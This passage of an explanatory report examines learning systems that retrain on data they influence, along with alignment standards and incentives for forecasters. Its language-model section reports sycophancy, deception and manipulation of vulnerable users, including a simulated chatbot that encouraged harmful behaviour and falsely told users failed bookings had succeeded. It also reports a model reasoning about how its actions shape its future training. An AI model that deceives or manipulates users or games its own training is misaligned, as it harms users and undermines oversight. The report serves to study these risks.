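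The sponsor can choose a smaller bonus for a longer campaign, so the average payment per round can approach zero. But no fixed total budget is enough to steer every no-regret program. A program that ignores the offer forgoes only a limited total reward, so its average regret becomes negligible over enough rounds. If the total budget is 10 times the full range of a program's ordinary rewards, some no-regret programs stay at the worse equilibrium in all but 120 rounds.

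In an advertising auction, the auctioneer sees every bid and could make such payments, but few others could. A regulator would have to monitor the companies' choices continuously and know their profits well enough to set the compensation. The method also can't help the two runaway platforms, because their equations have no acceptable equilibrium for payments to steer them toward.

### Agreeing on a common model

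Learners that cooperate can stabilise a population that one of them couldn't stabilise alone. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents* (Li, Yau and Wai, 2022) studies learners that each have their own users but agree to deploy the same model. The learners exchange parameters with their neighbours in a network but don't share their data.

Suppose three banks use squared error, and a one-unit change in a bank's model moves its customers' data by 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3 units. These numbers are the banks' sensitivities. The first bank's model would never settle if the bank trained alone. If all three banks fit one model to their pooled data, the average sensitivity is 0.7 and the common model settles. Li and colleagues prove that the common model settles when the average sensitivity is below a limit, whatever the individual sensitivities, and that some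 markets diverge once the average reaches that limit. They describe the learners with less sensitive users as mediators. In a simulation of 25 learners with an average sensitivity of 0.9, the group settled, but a learner with a sensitivity of 1.01 diverged when cut off from the others.

This result assumes that each bank's customers react only to that bank. When users react to several learners, agreement may not help. For example, if the two video platforms adopted a common schedule, the factor would still be 0.7, or 1.05 in the runaway case, because each platform's influences add up to the same number.

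Agreement can even destabilise platforms that would have settled separately. Suppose each minute on B adds 2 minutes of viewing on A, each minute on A adds only 0.1 on B, and each platform's influence on itself is 0.1. Separately, they settle with a factor of about 0.55, because A has little effect on B. With a common schedule of w minutes, A's users watch 1 + 2.1w and B's watch 1 + 0.2w, so the average grows by 1.15 minutes for every minute scheduled. The schedule keeps growing because B's minutes now rise with A's viewing as well as its own.

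*Federated learning* is a common way to train one model on data that stay with separate organisations, called clients. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to two linked levels of learning, such as choosing a training setting for everyone and then fitting models with it. Its condition for stability depends on weighted averages of the clients' sensitivities. In the example with three banks, giving the first bank 80% of the weight and the others 10% each would raise the average from 0.7 to 1.05, and the common model would no longer settle. Giving less weight to the most reactive customers makes the system more stable, but the model then fits those customers worse. The paper's experiments matched the predicted thresholds, but they used simulated reactions rather than real ones.

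Competitors may also be forbidden to cooperate this closely. An agreement between ride-hailing companies on a pricing model could amount to price-fixing, unlike one between hospitals on a diagnostic model.

### Users acting together

Users can steer a learner by changing the data they give it. Zrnic and colleagues cite a case reported by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, in which ride-hailing drivers logged out together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and came back when fares had risen. This is easier when the company reprices quickly, because drivers lose little income while they wait.

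In the video example, suppose a tenth of both platforms' users refuse to watch short clips. Average viewing immediately falls by 10%, from 3.33 to 3 minutes. As both platforms refit, everyone else sees fewer clips and watches less, and the schedules settle at 2.43 minutes, a fall of 27%. The feedback that raised viewing also amplifies the effect of the protest. A group whose behaviour doesn't depend on the schedule has the same stabilising effect as outside data. Lee and Zrnic point out that Zhu and colleagues found faster convergence for this reason.

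A much smaller group can succeed if it wants to plant a rare pattern rather than shift an average. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues show that the rarer a pattern is in everyone else's data, the fewer people need to use it before a model learns it. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) applied this idea to music fans who add a little-known artist's song to their own playlists at carefully chosen positions. In tests on a recommender model released by a streaming company, groups that controlled less than 0.01% of the training data got their song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared about equally often. Recommendations of other songs mostly stayed the same.

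Those fans targeted a fixed model-training process. The operators of a live service could filter out the pattern once they noticed it, and spammers or rival fans could use the same technique. Members also have to keep taking part after the first success, because a model retrained on newer data may lose the pattern.

### What the law requires

Several legal duties now affect these loops. Under Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, must explain the main parameters of their recommenders. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling (Article 38), undergo a yearly independent audit (Article 37), and give regulators and approved researchers access to data (Article 40). China's rules on recommendation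 algorithms, in force since March 2022, require services to let users turn off personalised recommendations or choose ones that ignore their personal characteristics.

Users who turn off profiling could supply some of the outside data that stabilises retraining. This data would be imperfect because people who change this setting probably differ from those who don't, and because a feed ranked by popularity still reflects what earlier models promoted.

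An audit of one company would miss its influence on a rival's users, because only the rival's logs record that influence. Researchers with data from both companies could look for it, but only if the two companies' models had varied independently. A right to see the data doesn't include a right to run an experiment that would vary the models independently.

### Who chooses the target

The share of outside data determines where the video platforms' schedules settle, but the equations can't show which share is best for users. In the live test, the platform measured satisfaction by likes, partly because they are easy to interpret. Other measures, such as what users say a month later, might have favoured different groups.

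Each method also lets a different party choose the outcome. A company that learns the response first will usually try to minimize its own loss, a sponsor chooses which equilibrium to pay for, and the client with the most weight in a federated system has the most effect on the common model. People outside these arrangements may bear the consequences, as B's users do when A changes its schedule.

Whoever steers the outcome needs enough influence to reach the target, and the same influence would let them reach worse outcomes. If A can schedule anything from 0 to 10 minutes and B simply retrains, A can make B settle anywhere from 1.11 to 7.78 minutes. A could bring B's users down to 2 minutes by scheduling 1.33 itself, or keep them watching for nearly 8 by scheduling 10. If A's influence on B were a tenth as strong, B would settle between 1.11 and 1.78 minutes. A could then do B's users little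 harm, but it also could not offset much harm from elsewhere.

Outside data and user refusals weaken the platforms' influence instead of using it, so a regulator worried about that influence might prefer them. But they would also make the platforms less able to guide users towards better videos, which is a drawback if the regulator wants that too.

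## Judging whether systems retrained on their own effects are aligned

A regulator who could bring both video platforms down to 2 minutes a visit would still have to decide whether users are better off at 2 minutes than at 3.33. An AI system is usually called *aligned* if it acts on the preferences of the people it serves. This definition is incomplete when the system also changes those preferences.

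### Whose preferences, and when

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and rates the first exposure at −100. But that exposure makes him a believer, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. After three exposures his ratings add up to +100, so a system that maximises their sum will convert him.

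A system that served Bob's initial preferences would not try to change his views. But if he already believed in conspiracies when engineers recorded his preferences, serving those preferences would keep him a believer. Retraining on fresh feedback might not help, because he would ask for the same content again.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a problem with each.

| Preferences the system serves | Main problem |
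|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Those the person had at the start | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Those of each moment, provided the system doesn't alter them | May allow almost no action |
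| Those of the present moment, ignoring the future | Still rewards some influence, such as clickbait |
| One set that someone has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| All those the person could come to have, each of which must find the system at least as good as its absence | Often allows only inaction |

Recommenders that learn to maximise clicks over time roughly follow the first standard. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to the second, because people rate an answer after reading it. One option is to treat a person's considered preferences, meaning what they would want on reflection, as the correct set. But even a reasonable choice can end badly. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it.

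Several of these standards compare outcomes with and without the system, which is ambiguous when there are two systems. Users of platform A watch 3.33 minutes. If A stopped scheduling clips and B's schedule stayed the same, they would watch 2.67 minutes. If B then refitted to its new log, they would watch 1.56, and if neither platform scheduled anything, they would watch 1. A's influence on its users is therefore 0.67, 1.78 or 2.33 minutes, depending on what the assessor assumes about B.

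Good accuracy can't show which preferences a system serves. Retraining brings the platforms' error to zero with viewing at 1 minute if they have no influence, at 3.33 minutes in the main example, and at 8 minutes if every influence is a quarter stronger. The companies' accuracy figures would look equally good and steady in all three cases, because a platform that only refits shows no lasting gap between schedule and viewing, however far it has moved its users.

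### How selection can supply an aim

Retraining alone gives a learner no incentive to change its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether this still holds when engineers also select among several learners. It uses two small tasks in which a learner can improve its later performance by changing its future data.

In the first task, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. This raises the squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round and lowers it by the other number's variance in the next. In the second task, the learner chooses between two actions. Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round, while cooperating earns 1 more in the next. Always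 cooperating averages 0 and always defecting averages −0.5, but the learner's training counts only the current round, so it should defect.

Ordinary learners behaved as intended in both tasks. Krueger and colleagues then used *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to change their future data, although no copy's own training rewarded this. Copies that happened to change their data had better results later, so they were less likely to be replaced.

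Even without selection, a training rule that counts only current rewards may favor actions that raise future rewards. A Q-learner trained this way cooperated in about 80–90% of rounds in three of five runs. It seldom changed its action, so its reward estimates for cooperating came mostly from rounds that followed cooperation, and its estimates for defecting came mostly from rounds that followed defection. The two estimates were therefore about equal.

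Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and how often they came back depended on how well the top article suited them. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Users' responses to articles were built into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can exploit such effects but not how often it does so in real services.

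A video company selects in a similar way when it tries several models on live traffic and keeps the one that produces the most watch time. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that economic competition could also select for models that influence outcomes.

In the two-platform example, however, these two kinds of selection favour opposite changes to A's schedules. A's own tests measure only viewing on A, so selection based on them favours longer schedules. Investors who backed whichever platform was gaining on the other would favour shorter schedules at A, because longer ones add three times as much viewing on B as on A. An assessor therefore needs to know who does the selecting and what they compare.

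Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to change the data by rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that any benefit from a change went to a different learner. This worked well in the two small tasks but not in the recommender simulation. The method also requires that the copies not affect each other, which would be hard to arrange for platforms that share users.

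### Forecasters that gain from changing the outcome

A forecaster that considers its own influence raises a different problem. A *scoring rule* rewards forecasts according to what happens. It is *proper* if a forecaster can't expect to score better by reporting probabilities other than those it believes. Squared error is proper when the forecast can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that work in this field usually assumes it can't.

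*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. Suppose a bank run has a 30% chance if a newspaper forecasts 30%, and each 10-point cut in the forecast lowers the chance by 3 points. The honest forecast is 30%, with an average squared error of 0.210. But a forecast of 15% lowers the chance to 25.5% and the error to 0.201. No other forecast has a lower error, so a forecaster scored on squared error does best by understating the risk by 10.5 points.

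This example shows that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may score better with a false forecast than with a self-fulfilling one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen under any strictly proper scoring rule. They also show that if people's response to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling, unless it gives some outcome zero probability. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

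A forecaster limited to self-fulfilling forecasts would still prefer some to others. In the paper's bank example, forecasting a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run is self-fulfilling in each case. The average squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the forecaster would avoid 60% but wouldn't care whether a run became unlikely or almost certain.

Better scoring rules help only partly. When an event has two outcomes and there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast can influence it, a scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. But the penalty for a given mistake must be vastly larger at some probabilities than at others, which makes the rule hard to use. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee this accuracy. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation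 in a model where the user can also audit forecasts.

Refitting removes the incentive, because the forecaster only matches the latest observed chance. If its forecasts settle, they settle on an honest one. But in the example with three self-fulfilling forecasts, a forecaster that starts at 59% and keeps refitting ends at 10%, while one that starts at 61% ends at 90%. The second forecaster is honest and isn't aiming for any outcome, yet it helps cause a bank run. Oesterheld and colleagues find that prediction markets also end up close to self-fulfilling forecasts if each trader is small, so having many forecasters doesn't guarantee a good outcome either.

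### Making forecasters compete

Hudson uses competition to remove the incentive in a related setting, where a decision maker asks for a forecast of what would happen under each possible action and then chooses one. In an example from Othman and Sandholm's earlier work, action 1 has a 50% chance of success and action 2 has a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker picks action 1 and the forecaster expects a score of −0.69. If it claims that action 1 has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks action 2 and the forecaster expects −0.56, because action 2's outcome is easier to predict.

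Now suppose there are two forecasters, and each receives its own score minus the other's. A more predictable outcome raises both scores, so neither gains by steering towards it. If one reports 20% for action 1 and the other reports the true probability of 50%, a decision maker who believes the higher forecast for each action picks action 1. The dishonest forecaster's expected score is then 0.22 lower than its rival's.

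Hudson proves that at every equilibrium of this scheme, the decision maker picks the best action and every forecast for that action is honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. In a simulation with eight actions, ordinary training made forecasts more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving, whereas they kept improving with zero-sum training. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

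The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson lists relaxing this assumption as future work. The list of actions must also be detailed enough that a forecast can affect the outcome only through the action chosen. Ordinary competition between the video platforms doesn't provide this protection, because each is judged on its own users, and if both earn money from watch time, both gain when people watch more.

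### Approving systems one at a time

Suppose an assessor allows a platform to raise viewing by at most half a minute above the 1 minute that people would watch without any clips. A and B would each pass if tested alone, at 1.25 and 1.11 minutes, but together they far exceed the limit. Stability tests have the same weakness, as the runaway platforms showed.

An assessor would also find it hard to decide which platform is responsible. Removing A's schedule would eventually cut viewing on A by 1.78 minutes, and removing B's would cut it by 2.08. These cuts add up to 3.86 minutes, but the two platforms together raised viewing by only 2.33. Most of the increase depends on both platforms being present, so an assessor can't set a limit for the group by adding up separate limits for its members.

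### Evidence from language models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT flatter users and encourage their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one of several changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because most tests looked good and users in a small A/B test liked the model.

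The case shows that a model can win user approval and do well on tests even though its developer considers it harmful. It also shows that checking changes separately can miss their combined effect, although these were changes to one model, not several learners. The update was live for only a few days, so it tells us little about how such a model would change people's preferences over many rounds of retraining. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT evolves.

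In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a similar incentive by repeatedly training a small Llama model on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use or theft. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise those users from their background information and encourage them, while treating everyone else appropriately. Training did not change the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

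Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. In another setting, the chatbot learned to tell users that failed travel bookings had succeeded. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped doing this but learned to talk users out of travelling.

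These results come from simulated users and one model at a time. If a chatbot taught some people to expect encouragement, their ratings might push a rival's chatbot in the same direction, but the experiment didn't test this. The results do show why an assessor shouldn't rely on average effects or standard tests.

A model might also take its own training into account. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of the safety organisation Apollo Research report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect future models, for example that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later. The model did this unprompted, in test environments that didn't mention training. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this developed from reasoning about how to earn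 rewards during training.

In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep those goals by behaving well during training. This weakens the argument that a system trained on past data does not aim to influence later data. The examples don't show that the reasoning changed what any later model learned, or that a model tried to influence a rival's training.

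### Whether the effects are too small to matter

A sceptic could object that most field experiments have found small effects on opinions, that the theory assumes unrealistically simple users, and that each of these cases involves only one learner. This is a fair objection to any claim that real markets are already moving people far from what they would want on reflection, which none of the evidence above establishes.

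But a system can seriously harm a few users while barely changing the average. If it lowered the wellbeing of 2% of its users by 50 points on a 100-point scale and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 1 point. Small effects can also grow through feedback. If users of both video platforms permanently wanted 0.1 minutes more, viewing would eventually rise by 0.33 minutes with the factor per round at 0.7, but by only 0.11 minutes if the factor were 0.1. So whether a small effect stays small depends on the strength of the feedback, which a short experiment on one platform can't measure.

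The theory's simplicity can favour either side. Limited free time would stop viewing from growing indefinitely, but habits that persist after a schedule changes could make the effects harder to reverse.

### Checks an assessor could run

Fybish and Susnjak propose a matrix that compares how strongly a model's predictions influence outcomes with how serious the effects could be. An assessor could use a comparison like this to decide how many of the following checks a system needs.

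1. State whose preferences count, when to measure them, and what rival systems would do if this one were absent. Survey some people who have stopped using the system as well as current users.
2. Find every stage at which results from live users decide which model survives. Run the same training and selection procedure on the small tasks of Krueger and colleagues.
3. Report effects separately for the users who respond most strongly, and read a sample of the conversations or sessions the model trained on.
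4. Change one system, wait for its rivals to retrain, and measure the effect in every company's log.
5. Set limits for the combined outcome. Simulate all the systems together from several starting points, in case small differences lead to very different results.
6. For language models, search transcripts from throughout training for reasoning about how an answer will affect later training.
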